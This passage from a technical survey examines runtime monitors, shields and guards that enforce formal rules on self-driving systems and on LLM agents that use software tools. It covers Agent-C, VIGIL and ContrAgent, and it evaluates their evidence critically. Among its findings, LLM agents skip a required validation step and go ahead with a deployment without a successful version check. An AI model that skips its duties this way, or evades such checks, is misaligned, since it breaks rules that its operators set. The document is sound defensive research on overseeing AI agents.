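*Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, January 2024) presented one of the more complete monitors of this kind, before the one Jian and colleagues used at the Chinese competition. Yu, Zhao and colleagues divided the driving rules in China's traffic regulations into 93 provisions and tested six articles. Each MTL formula has the form "trigger → judgment". For example, touching a lane line triggers the rule against driving on it. The triggers form a hierarchy, since overtaking includes changing lanes and changing lanes includes crossing a line. The monitor can therefore skip the more complex rules until the simpler trigger occurs.

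Yu and colleagues used recorded traffic to set thresholds for vague terms. In 99% of lane changes, drivers spent at most six seconds on the line, so the monitor reports a violation after six seconds. For the rule that a lane change must not "impede" others, they looked at whether the driver behind braked noticeably or swerved, and whether the gap was safe. The resulting minimum gap is 13.6 m at equal speeds and 30.6 m if the car behind is 5 m/s faster.

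The paper says a monitor for law enforcement should avoid false alarms, yet with the gap it chose, the monitor wrongly flags 24% of compliant lane changes in the data used to set that gap. With a stricter limit on false alarms, the monitor would have missed more real violations.

| Rule | Cases checked | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed limits | 18,953 | 95.1% |
| Following distance on motorways | 18,261 | 84.5% |
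| Lane changes | 3,729 | 19.3% |
| Driving on a lane line | 4,181 | 4.0% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 9.9% |
| Turning left across oncoming traffic | 5,467 | 1.8% |

The first two rates mostly reflect congestion. The speed rule includes a minimum of 100 km/h in the left lane of some motorways, and the distance rule requires 50 m even in slow traffic. One flagged car was driving at 55.5 km/h with a gap of 19.7 m, which isn't reckless in a traffic jam. The lane-change figure is also hard to interpret because, with a false-alarm rate of 24%, the monitor could flag more violations in lawful traffic than it found.

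Yu and colleagues also installed the monitor in an automated truck and staged three violations on a closed road. The monitor detected all three and needed about 1.3 milliseconds of computing time. When the truck drove along a lane line starting at second 30, the monitor raised the alarm at second 36, as the formula requires.

The monitor is described as independent, but it received the positions of surrounding objects from the truck's own driving system. If that system failed to detect the car ahead, the following-distance rule would never trigger. The larger tests used drone recordings, so they don't show how the monitor performs with a vehicle's own imperfect perception.

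### Learning a rule from a vision-language model

Some duties are hard to express in distances and times. Drivers have to make way for an ambulance, but how they should do so depends on the road and the traffic. A vision-language model can judge such scenes from images, but it is slow. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LSRE*, trained a much faster classifier on a large model's judgments:

1. The vision-language model examines every tenth frame from four cameras and labels it safe or unsafe. The next nine frames get the same label.
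2. A second network, called a world model, compresses the images into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how these numbers change as the car drives.
3. A small classifier learns to distinguish safe from unsafe lists.
4. On the road, only the world model and the classifier run. They also score the next 50 predicted steps, so the alarm can come before the danger is visible.

Cheng and colleagues tested LSRE in the CARLA simulator on approaching emergency vehicles, construction zones and stopped school buses. For comparison, they had GPT-5 mini judge every frame. In the less familiar scenes, LSRE had only ten training clips per scenario.

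| Measure | LSRE | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar scenes | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Unsafe frames detected, familiar scenes | 94.4% | 90.4% |
| Accuracy, less familiar scenes | 81.3% | 84.8% |
| Unsafe frames detected, less familiar scenes | 87.4% | 89.7% |
| Average warning time, by type of event | 1.5 to 3.3 s | 0.05 to 0.45 s |
| Median computing time | 9.4 ms | 2,917 ms |

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 40 m before GPT-5 mini, which ran on a remote server, responds, and 13 cm before LSRE does. However, LSRE flagged about 25% of the safe frames in the familiar emergency-vehicle clips, compared with 2% for GPT-5 mini, as calculated from the accuracy and detection rates. Some of these flags may be early warnings that the frame-by-frame test counts as errors.

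In half an hour of ordinary simulated driving, LSRE flagged 0.98% of frames, or about 18 seconds in total. Without a filter that ignores small fluctuations in the score, it flagged 8.29%, or about two and a half minutes.

A learned rule is much harder to inspect than a formula. With the stop-sign formula, an investigator can see that the car stood for two seconds instead of three, and a lawyer can dispute the three-second requirement. LSRE outputs a risk score but doesn't identify which provision the car may be violating. Nobody can read from its weights, or from those of an end-to-end policy, how close an ambulance has to be before the car must react. If the law changes, engineers have to relabel the data and retrain the classifier, whereas in a formula they might only have to change a number.

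Cheng and colleagues say the frame-by-frame test mainly measures how closely a classifier reproduces a vision-language model's judgments. If the vision-language model misjudges what a duty requires, the classifier can learn the same mistake.

LSRE also doesn't determine whether the car broke a rule. In the test of warning times, an emergency-vehicle event begins when the emergency vehicle becomes visible within 30 m, whatever the ego vehicle is doing. A car that is already pulling over could therefore set off the same alarm as one that is blocking the road. A developer could avoid this by using the classifier only for the premise, "an emergency vehicle needs to pass", and writing the car's duty as a formula. The classifier's output could still be wrong, but people could check it against recordings, and a lawyer could read the rest of the rule.

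## Blocking or correcting unlawful actions

To keep a car from running a red light, a shield has to block the action that makes the violation unavoidable, which may come well before the car reaches the stop line.

### Shields as games

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the policy and its environment. In each round, the environment determines what happens around the car, and then the policy chooses an action. The policy loses if the trace ever violates the specification, which has to be a safety property. Before the car drives, a program finds the winning states, from which the policy can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. During the drive, the shield allows only actions that lead to winning states.

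*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to compute the winning states. The program starts with the set of states that violate the rule and works backwards, repeatedly adding every state from which the environment can force the system into the set, whatever the policy does. When there are no more states to add, all states outside the set are winning.

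In a simple example, a road is divided into cells, and a car is d cells from the stop line of a light that stays red. The car's speed is 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. In each step, the car can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves at the new speed. At d = 0 the car is at the line, and any further movement breaks the rule.

Before the car crosses the line, the only lost state is d = 0 at speed 2, where the car can slow only to speed 1 and so has to cross. At d = 1 and speed 2, it can still slow to 1, reach the line, and then slow to 0.

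Suppose the car is at d = 2 with speed 1. If it accelerates, it moves two cells and arrives at d = 0 with speed 2. This step breaks no rule, so a program that checks only one step ahead allows the acceleration. The shield blocks it because the car would have to cross the line in the next step.

| Cells to the line | Speeds a one-step check allows | Speeds the shield allows |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
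| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The game can also handle rules about duration if its states include a timer. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a controller fills a 100-litre water tank at up to 2 litres per second and must keep the valve open for at least three seconds after opening it. Their shield doesn't let the controller open the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because 6 more litres could flow in before the valve may be closed. A shield for the stop-sign rule would need a similar timer for the three-second stop.

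Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits its model could then cause a violation. The shield also doesn't need to analyse the policy, so the policy can be a neural network of any size. In one experiment, a network played the submarine game *Seaquest* from images of the screen, and the shield kept it from breaking two rules about when to surface. However, the shield received the submarine's depth and oxygen level from the simulator, not from the images. A shield in a car has to rely on perception software and, like a monitor, can fail when that software does.

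A shield can give the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the policy's choice and replace it if it isn't allowed. Replacement also works for a policy that has finished training. If the policy ranks several actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked one that it allows. A policy that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid the blocked actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

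### When the brakes might fail

In the grid example, the brakes always work. If any attempt to slow down could fail, then in the worst case every attempt would fail. Nothing would guarantee that a moving car could stop, so the shield would prevent it from setting off.

Koenighofer and colleagues describe shields that use probabilities to avoid this. If each attempt to slow down fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a car at d = 1 with speed 1 crosses the line only if two attempts in a row fail, which happens 0.01% of the time. At d = 0 with speed 1, one failure is enough, so the probability is 1%. A shield with a risk limit of 0.1% lets the car drive at speed 1 until it is one cell from the line, then makes it brake. If that attempt fails, no remaining action meets the limit, and the shield needs a fallback, such as the action with the lowest risk.

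The limit applies to each decision, not to the whole drive. Koenighofer and colleagues give an example in which a policy keeps its total risk over four steps below 10% only if it takes a certain risky action at most once. Their shield allows that action at every step because the policy could always behave safely afterward, but a policy that takes it every time exceeds the 10% total.

Tolerating some risk can make a policy much more useful. In a simulation by Koenighofer and colleagues, a drone delivered packages in wind. A shield that allowed no risk of collision forced it to fly all the way around a building. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk let it take a shorter route between two buildings.

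Current methods can compute shields for models with billions of states, but Koenighofer and colleagues expect that real applications may need far larger models. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. Its demonstrations use small grid worlds. A road with many vehicles, each with a continuous position and speed, has too many states for a precomputed shield, so driving systems usually check a few candidate manoeuvres while the car is moving.

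### Checking a language model's manoeuvres

Lin, Illing and Althoff (2025), in *SANDRA*, apply this kind of check to a language model that chooses manoeuvres. Their system, SanDRA, works in five steps:

1. A program describes the scene in words, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles.
2. The language model ranks its three best manoeuvres. Each combines a speed action (keep speed, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane action (stay, move left or move right).
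3. A program turns each manoeuvre into a formula and joins it with three of the German rules that Maierhofer and colleagues formalized, on safe distance, unnecessary braking and speed limits. "Accelerate and stay in lane", for example, becomes G(a > 0.2 m/s²) ∧ G(in_current_lane).
4. For each moment in the next few seconds, the program computes which states the car could reach while satisfying the combined formula and avoiding other vehicles. If there are none at some moment, it rejects the manoeuvre.
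5. The car carries out the highest-ranked manoeuvre that passes. If none does, it follows a fail-safe trajectory, which usually brings it to a stop.

In one recorded German street scene, the car approached a traffic light at 7.7 m/s with the instruction "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate into the right lane, which failed because the vehicle ahead blocked the reachable set, leaving it empty after 2.4 seconds. The second choice, moving right at constant speed, also failed. The third, slowing down in the current lane, avoided a collision but failed once SanDRA added the traffic rules. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which the rule on unnecessary braking forbids. The car therefore made a fail-safe stop. SanDRA counts abrupt braking as justified during a fail-safe manoeuvre, so the fallback may brake abruptly even when the rule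 bars the language model from choosing to do so.

In 800 recorded urban scenes, at least one of GPT-4o's three manoeuvres passed the safety check 99.8% of the time. This result covers only collisions. Lin and colleagues left out traffic rules because human drivers in such recordings often break them, and they used the other vehicles' recorded paths as predictions. GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds on average to respond, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 77 m. The safety check took 0.033 seconds. Checking all 12 possible manoeuvres without a language model was faster than waiting for GPT-4o's answer.

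Lin and colleagues also ran SanDRA in a closed-loop motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier driver based on a language model. The "most likely" prediction assumes that other vehicles keep their current speed, while the "set-based" one covers every movement they could make within assumed limits. The table shows the results for dense traffic on four lanes.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps with no collision or violation, out of 30 | Distance in completed runs | Fail-safe steps |
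|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 53.3% | 8.0 | 94.8 m | – |
| SanDRA, most likely, no rules | 73.3% | 10.9 | 93.7 m | 6.8% |
| SanDRA, most likely, with rules | 96.7% | 19.9 | 68.4 m | 25.0% |
| SanDRA, set-based, no rules | 100% | 14.1 | 88.6 m | 7.4% |
| SanDRA, set-based, with rules | 100% | 20.9 | 70.1 m | 26.9% |

With set-based predictions, adding the rules to the check increased the number of successful steps by about half, but it also shortened the distance travelled by a fifth and more than tripled the share of fail-safe steps. Lin and colleagues explain that in most runs the car started too close to the vehicle ahead and first had to brake to open a gap. Even the best version fell short in 9 of 30 steps, mostly because it braked unnecessarily.

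The absence of collisions is limited evidence of safety. Each setting had 30 runs of about six seconds, three from each of ten starting situations. Even if all 30 runs were independent, zero collisions would be consistent with a collision rate of almost 10%.

### What a non-empty set proves

Lin and colleagues describe manoeuvres that pass the check with set-based predictions as provably safe, but passing doesn't prove safety by itself. Computing the exact set of reachable states is generally infeasible, so the program computes a larger set that contains it. If the larger set is empty, the exact one is too, and the program is right to reject the manoeuvre. But the exact set may be empty even when the larger one isn't.

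Overestimating the reachable set does not invalidate proofs about neural-network controllers, which have to show that *every* trajectory avoids the forbidden states. It can invalidate SanDRA's proof that at least *one* compliant trajectory exists, because the larger set can contain states that no real car could reach.

SanDRA models the car as a point that can accelerate sideways at up to 4 m/s², however slowly it is moving forwards. If the car is stopped right behind a broken-down van with a free lane to its left, the point can move directly sideways into that lane, so the lane change passes the check. A real car has to move forwards to turn, and it may not have enough room.

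A planner can close this gap by searching the computed sets for a specific trajectory, which a program can then check with a realistic model of the car. If the trajectory passes, a compliant trajectory certainly exists in the model. Lin and colleagues used a planner in the street scene, but in the closed-loop tests the simulator carried out the chosen manoeuvres directly, so those results don't show how well this step works.

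The guarantee also depends on predictions of what other road users will do. A prediction of constant speed is wrong as soon as the driver ahead brakes. Set-based predictions cover that case, though Lin and colleagues used them to predict only 1.6 seconds ahead, compared with 3 seconds for the most likely paths. Even with set-based predictions, SanDRA uses the most likely paths to check the traffic rules. It can therefore rule out a collision with a car that brakes hard, but its check of the safe-distance rule assumes the car keeps its speed.

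The car may still be moving fast when the prediction ends after 1.6 seconds, since braking to a stop from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² takes 3.3 seconds. The fail-safe trajectory covers the time after the prediction ends. The car begins a new manoeuvre only if it will have another fail-safe trajectory available afterwards. Otherwise it carries out the one it already has. By induction, it always has a fail-safe trajectory, provided that it had one at the start and that other road users stay within the assumed limits.

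The closed-loop tests provide little evidence about this last safeguard. The simulator had no emergency manoeuvres, so Lin and colleagues used a stronger version of its "slower" command instead. Most runs also began with too small a gap, so the car may not have had a safe way out at the start.

### Repairing a planned trajectory

A full stop is a drastic response to a small violation, and Lin and colleagues mention trajectory repair as a way to make such stops rarer. *Traffic-Rule-Compliant Trajectory Repair via Satisfiability Modulo Theories and Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2024) combines an SMT solver with reachable sets to determine whether and how a program can repair a trajectory that breaks a rule. Repairing the trajectory saves the time needed to plan a new one from scratch.

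*REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024), from the group that built LawBreaker, uses a different method of repair for Apollo. It intercepts each planned trajectory before the trajectory reaches the control software and computes its robustness under Chinese traffic law. If the robustness is below a chosen threshold, *REDriver* changes the plan.

In their example, the car approaches a light that is about to turn red. The formula applies within 2 m of the stop line, so until the car reaches that zone, the robustness is the distance to the line minus 2 m.

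| Time | Distance to line | Light | Robustness of the plan so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 44.0 m | green | 42.0 |
| 2 s | 30.7 m | yellow | 28.7 |
| 4 s | 19.2 m | yellow | 17.2 |
| 6 s | 8.15 m | yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 s | 0.75 m past it | red | 0 (violation) |

With a threshold of 10, the program selects the point at 6 seconds, where the robustness first falls below the threshold. It then computes gradients, which indicate how much the robustness would change if each variable at that point changed slightly. The distance to the line has the largest gradient, 0.5. To raise the robustness by 3.85, the program moves the point back by 3.85/0.5 = 7.7 m. The new robustness is 13.85, more than necessary, because the formula also includes the distance to the junction. The two distances are equal here, so the move increases both.

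The repaired plan still breaks the rule, because its last point remains 0.75 m past the line. To reach that point, the car would also have to average 8.3 m/s over the last two seconds, but the plan gives its speed as 4 to 5 m/s. Sun and colleagues don't model how position and speed depend on each other, because that would essentially mean rebuilding Apollo's planner. Instead, they rely on Apollo producing new plans as it drives, each of which REDriver can correct. They prove that a correction always increases robustness, but this doesn't prove that the car will obey the law.

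They tested REDriver at three junctions where Apollo often broke the traffic-light rule. The table shows how many of 100 runs complied.

| Junction | Apollo 7.0 alone | Threshold 0 | Best threshold | Threshold 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 81 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 96 | 24 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 55 | 39 |

With a threshold of 0, REDriver sometimes reacts too late. At 1.0 and above, it starts changing lawful plans, because many of these have a robustness of exactly 1. At the single-direction junction, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 increased the share of plans REDriver changed from 3.6% to 42.6%, and the number of compliant runs fell from 96 to 35. Developers therefore have to tune the threshold carefully. Computing time is less of a problem, at under 2.5 milliseconds on average.

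The large gains at the first two junctions came from making Apollo drive on rather than stop. Apollo had been too hesitant there and sometimes waited at a green light with enough room to pass. The formula, which comes from LawBreaker, counts this as a violation even though the law may not. At the T-junction, heavy traffic often triggered Apollo's own stop command, which overrode REDriver's corrections because it takes precedence over the planned trajectory. That precedence is sensible, since a program that enforces traffic rules shouldn't be able to cancel an emergency stop.

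### Limiting an end-to-end driver's commands

REDriver needs a planned trajectory and predictions of the traffic, which an end-to-end policy may not provide. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, correct the final steering and pedal commands instead. They attached their guard to TransFuser v6, a network that drives using cameras, lidar and radar, without retraining it.

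The guard represents the pedals as a single number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). Four rules set upper limits on this number, one each for obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights and pedestrians. If more than one applies, the guard uses the strictest. A fifth rule limits steering at high speed. The guard then replaces the network's command with the closest one that satisfies all the limits, an operation called projection.

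For a red light, the guard first computes the highest speed from which the car could still stop, given the distance d to the line and a braking rate a. It compares this with the current speed v, using a scale c to convert the difference into a pedal command:

v_stop = √(2ad),  limit = (v_stop − v)/c

If the line is 12.5 m away and the car can brake at 4 m/s², the safe speed is √(2 × 4 × 12.5) = 10 m/s. If the car is driving at 12 m/s and the scale is 5 m/s, the limit is (10 − 12)/5 = −0.4. A throttle command of 0.3 exceeds this limit, so the guard replaces it with braking at 0.4 and leaves the steering unchanged. At 8 m/s, the limit would be +0.4, and the guard would allow the throttle command.

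This correction doesn't guarantee that the car will stop in time. From 12 m/s, stopping within 12.5 m takes a deceleration of 5.8 m/s², more than the 4 m/s² in the calculation. Whether braking at 0.4 is enough depends on the car. At exactly 10 m/s the limit is 0, so the guard cuts the throttle but doesn't brake, even though the car must now brake at 4 m/s² to stop at the line. Under the barrier certificate for a red light, the policy had to brake at the full assumed rate as soon as the car reached this boundary. The safety buffer in the guard's distance measurement leaves some room for delay.

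Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, a benchmark in the CARLA simulator with 100 pairs of short routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other uses unfamiliar ones.

| Routes | Success, no guard | Success, with guard | Driving score, no guard | Driving score, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
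| Familiar | 93.3% | 92.3% | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Unfamiliar | 70.7% | 81.3% | 79.5 | 80.0 |

On unfamiliar routes, the success rate rose by 10.6 percentage points, or 15% in relative terms. Collisions with pedestrians fell by 53%, from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%. Collisions with fixed objects fell from 15.0% to 7.7%, and those with vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. The best other learned driver on the benchmark's public leaderboard, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 75.0% of unfamiliar routes. A driver with access to the simulator's true state reached 95.3%, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

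Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran only the guarded version themselves and took the unguarded network's scores from the leaderboard. They call the comparison paired and attribute every difference to the guard. Both versions used the same network weights, but chance differences between the two sets of runs could account for part of the gap. A gain of 10.6 points is probably too large to be only chance, but a loss of one point on familiar routes could be.

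The guard also made the car drive too slowly on more of the unfamiliar routes (92.0%, up from 72.3%), and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On Bench2Drive, a benchmark of more familiar situations, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 94.8%, so the car failed about five times as often. Adding the guard is worthwhile only if the car encounters enough unfamiliar hazards, or if collisions matter much more than delays.

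The guard gets most of its information about the scene from the network it is supposed to correct, including the detected objects, the map of the surroundings and the planned path. If the network fails to detect a red light, the guard sets no limit and the car drives through. Radar provides an independent check for solid objects. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard braked because radar detected the wall. But radar can't tell whether a light is red, so the guard has no comparable protection against the network's mistakes about traffic lights.

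### Safe actions that lead nowhere

A shield can prevent every violation and still leave a system unable to finish its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) calls an action a "safe dead end" if it passes an immediate safety check but leaves the policy no chance of completing its task safely. The paper studies vision-language-action models controlling simulated household robots that search for, pick up and fetch objects.

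Their solution, feasible-future decoding, weights each action by what could follow it. In its simplest form, the weight is the probability that the policy chooses the action, multiplied by the probability that it then completes the task safely. Suppose a policy chooses A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, but completes the task safely in only 10% of cases after A and 50% after B. The weights are 0.06 and 0.20, so the robot should prefer B. If the task could not be completed safely after A, A's weight would be zero.

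The second probability depends on the policy as well as the situation. A different policy might finish safely from a state where this one can't. Solving a safety game, in contrast, determines whether *any* sequence of actions could avoid a violation, even one the policy would never choose.

Computing these probabilities exactly is impractical while the robot is moving, so the practical version, VICS-G, uses a rough score based on recent events, such as failed attempts and collisions. It intervenes only in certain cases, such as when the policy is about to repeat an action that just failed. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with the unmodified policy and with RCD, a more cautious method that considers only the safety of the next action. The table shows results for three of their six settings, including a cost for unsafe events such as collisions.

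| Task | Success: policy / RCD / VICS-G | Average safety cost: policy / RCD / VICS-G |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 89% / 78% / 89% | 1.7 / 0.9 / 1.6 |
| Find an object | 78% / 68% / 76% | 8.0 / 0.9 / 3.4 |
| Fetch an object | 49% / 31% / 51% | 15.1 / 3.0 / 10.8 |

RCD had the lowest cost, partly because its runs ended earlier and it failed more often. In one example, where the robot had to find an apple, the unmodified policy failed at a cost of 23, RCD stopped without finding it at a cost of 3, and VICS-G found it at a cost of 11. Comparing costs alone would favor RCD, even though it failed the task.

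Across all six settings, VICS-G reduced the cost by 1.9% to 57.5%, and its success rate stayed within 2.5 percentage points of the policy's. But it isn't clear that looking ahead caused the improvement. The largest reduction was in the search for objects, where VICS-G had a lower cost and a higher success rate when Nguyen and colleagues switched off the part of the score that estimates the future. The rest of the method, which includes reacting to failed attempts, must have produced the benefit there.

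Another version simulates four possible futures for each candidate action, at one early decision per run. It raised the share of tasks completed with no safety cost from 27.9% (48 of 172 runs) to 30.2% (52 of 172), a difference that could easily be chance. Neither version guarantees safety, and when VICS-G finds no acceptable alternative, the robot carries out the policy's original action.

### Where stopping is unlawful

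Koenighofer and colleagues suggest braking as a possible fallback when a car has left the winning states. SanDRA's fail-safe trajectory usually ends in a standstill, and the guard on TransFuser v6 can only slow the car down. But a standstill can be unlawful, as the German motorway rules that Maierhofer and colleagues formalized include a ban on stopping. SanDRA's tests left out that rule. On motorways, a fail-safe trajectory can instead end by handing control to a verified cruise controller that follows the vehicle ahead.

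In one test by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the network planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard couldn't find an acceptable way forward, so it stopped the car, and the benchmark recorded a timeout instead of a collision. On a real road, a car that stops partly in the oncoming lane blocks traffic and may cause a crash. None of the guard's five rules forbids stopping there, and the guard can't plan a path back to the correct lane.

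A safety game can prevent such stops if its specification forbids them. For example, if the car must never stand still on a railway crossing, it may enter only when it is certain to get off on the other side. The vehicle ahead could stop at any moment, so the shield blocks the car from entering the crossing until there is enough free space beyond it. The shield therefore intervenes several seconds before the car would have had to stop there. A shield that treats every standstill as safe would let the car follow the queue onto the tracks.

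A shield can keep a car from moving more easily than it can make the car move. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can block actions that make a goal unreachable, such as a drone using up its battery before it arrives. But if the rule only requires the drone to arrive *eventually*, the shield has no definite point at which to step in, because the policy might still get the drone there by itself. A deadline solves this problem, as it does for monitors. If a car has to leave an intersection within 60 seconds, the shield can calculate the last moment at which the car can still do so, and make it leave then.

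Sometimes no action satisfies every rule. If a pedestrian steps out in front of a car that is already on a railway crossing, the car can either stop on the tracks or hit the pedestrian. No shield can be computed for a requirement that no action meets, so Koenighofer and colleagues recommend relaxing the requirement where possible. The shield then needs a ranking of the rules, such as a rulebook, to determine that the ban on stopping on the tracks should be relaxed.

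## Enforcing formal policies on AI agents that use software tools

A shield can also check a large language model that operates software rather than a car. Developers turn such a model into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions it can call to read a database, send an email or issue a refund. Like an end-to-end driver, the agent is a learned function from observations to actions.

The parts of a driving specification have direct counterparts for agents that use software tools. The action is a tool call, made up of the tool's name and arguments. The trace is the log of calls and their results. The rules come from a company handbook or a tool's documentation instead of a traffic code. Papers on agents call these rules "policies", a word that in robotics means the learned system itself.

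A typical rule is that the agent must verify a customer's identity before issuing a refund. With the operator O ("once"), which looks into the past, the rule becomes:

G( refund → O verified )

This formula fixes the order of the two steps but doesn't say whose identity the agent must verify. A stricter version adds a condition on the data:

G( refund(order) → O verified(owner(order)) )

The difference shows in a log of five calls:

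| Call | Result | First formula | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up order 17 | Belongs to Ana | – | – |
| 2. Verify the customer by email | Ana | – | – |
| 3. Refund order 17 | Refunded | satisfied | satisfied |
| 4. Look up order 18 | Belongs to Ben | – | – |
| 5. Refund order 18 | Not yet run | satisfied | violated |

A shield that enforces the second formula rejects the fifth call before the refund tool runs.

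Prohibitions are easier to enforce on agents that use software tools than on self-driving cars. The name and arguments of a tool call are exact text, so a program can recognize a refund without interpreting camera images. A shield can also block the refund at the last moment, whereas a car has to start slowing down long before a red light.

### Rejecting a call before it runs

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present a system called Agent-C. Developers write its rules with terms such as "Before", "After" and "Forall". One rule says that before the agent looks up an order, it must have found a user by email, and the order must belong to that user. A program reads the owner from the shop's database, because the log may not contain it. Agent-C then handles each call as follows:

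1. The language model writes a tool call.
2. A program translates the rules, the log and the new call into first-order logic, which can make statements about "all" or "some" calls.
3. An SMT solver determines whether any continuation of the log could still satisfy the rules.
4. If so, the call runs. If not, the program discards it and the model tries again.

The test used τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in which another language model simulates the customer. A run counts as a success only if the agent completed the task and followed the rules.

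| Agent and domain | Followed the rules: alone / with Agent-C | Task success: alone / with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% / 100% | 76.5% / 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% / 100% | 42.0% / 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% / 100% | 71.0% / 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% / 100% | 38.0% / 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% / 100% | 25.5% / 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% / 100% | 17.3% / 35.8% |

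Kamath and colleagues chose this definition of success themselves, and under it preventing violations can raise the score even if the agent completes no more tasks. With Qwen3-32B, tasks took an average of 480 seconds with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it.

The 100% score means the agents followed the rules as the developers wrote them in Agent-C's language. Kamath and colleagues prove that if the log complies before a call and Agent-C allows the call, the log still complies afterwards. When the same formulas are used to enforce the rules and to grade compliance, the score has to be 100%, whether or not the formulas match the handbook.

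Two formulas printed in the paper differ from the rules in the shop's handbook. The handbook lets customers identify themselves by email or by name and postcode, but the formula for looking up orders accepts only email, so it would block the agent from helping customers verified by name and postcode. The handbook also requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The refund formula doesn't check that the gift card is already on the customer's account, so other software has to do that.

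Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the formulas from the handbook. The model's formulas contained checks that the hand-written ones lacked, yet the agent again scored 100%.

"Complies" also has a weak meaning for duties. If a rule requires a later step, the log complies as long as the agent could still take that step. If the agent stops without taking it, the session ends in an error state with the duty unfulfilled.

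### Taking rules from documentation

Agents increasingly use "skills", which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools that often come from other companies. A skill's documentation states rules in ordinary language, but usually no program enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate these rules into formulas, which a separate program checks against the log.

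In one of their examples, from automated driving, an agent finds moving objects in dashcam video. It must first estimate how the camera moved, and the rules require it to validate this estimate before using it. In a recorded run, the agent validated only the final output, which had the right format. No single call was wrong, but the agent had skipped the required validation of the estimate. In the formula for this rule, whenever a step uses a file x, an earlier step must have validated x, so validating one file doesn't count as validating another.

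VIGIL turns the log into a list of facts and assumes that anything not on the list did not happen. For each rule, it uses an SMT solver to check whether the facts contradict the rule. If they do, the solver also returns a minimal set of conflicting conditions, which identifies the call responsible. VIGIL can block a call that is forbidden or lacks a required earlier step. When the run ends, it checks any duties that are still open.

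The main test used 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. VIGIL detected 69 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 compliant runs, for a recall of 95.8% and a precision of 89.6%. A language model that judged the whole log detected 48 violations, with 5 false alarms.

As with driving monitors, precision would be much lower if violations were rare. If one run in 100 broke a rule, about nine in ten alarms would be false. The test used recorded runs, so it doesn't show how blocking affects task success, though VIGIL would have interrupted a tenth of the compliant runs. The solver's check took 0.27 seconds per run. The whole process took 4.38 seconds, mostly for the translation, which developers could store and reuse.

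Some false alarms came from mistranslated rules. One rule applied only to bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent that had moved a single appointment.

Li and colleagues also applied VIGIL to 216 runs with published skills. It raised 44 alerts, 34 of which they confirmed as violations. In one case, the software company Databricks had instructed agents in its documentation to stop if its command-line program was missing or outdated. Other skills in the same package included deployment instructions but didn't repeat this condition, and the agent went ahead without a successful version check.

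### Duties and assumptions

A rule that something must "eventually" happen has a deadline when it applies to an AI agent, because the agent's session ends. A monitor on a vehicle may never reach a verdict on such a rule. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version of LTL for finite traces, in which a duty can remain unmet during the session but counts as violated if it is still unmet at the end.

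ContrAgent writes each rule as a contract with two parts. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorization data from another service. The guarantee describes what the agent must then do, such as obtaining approval before any refund and refunding no more than $42. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a short explanation. If the other service fails to provide valid data, its report attributes the failure to the surroundings instead of the agent.

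ContrAgent evaluates contracts with automata, much like a driving monitor, without calling a language model. The live test ran Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent on SOPBench, which contains customer-service procedures from seven domains.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without the rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.91 s |
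| Second language model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

With a weaker agent, putting the rules in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, the agent completed only 68% of permitted tasks under ContrAgent.

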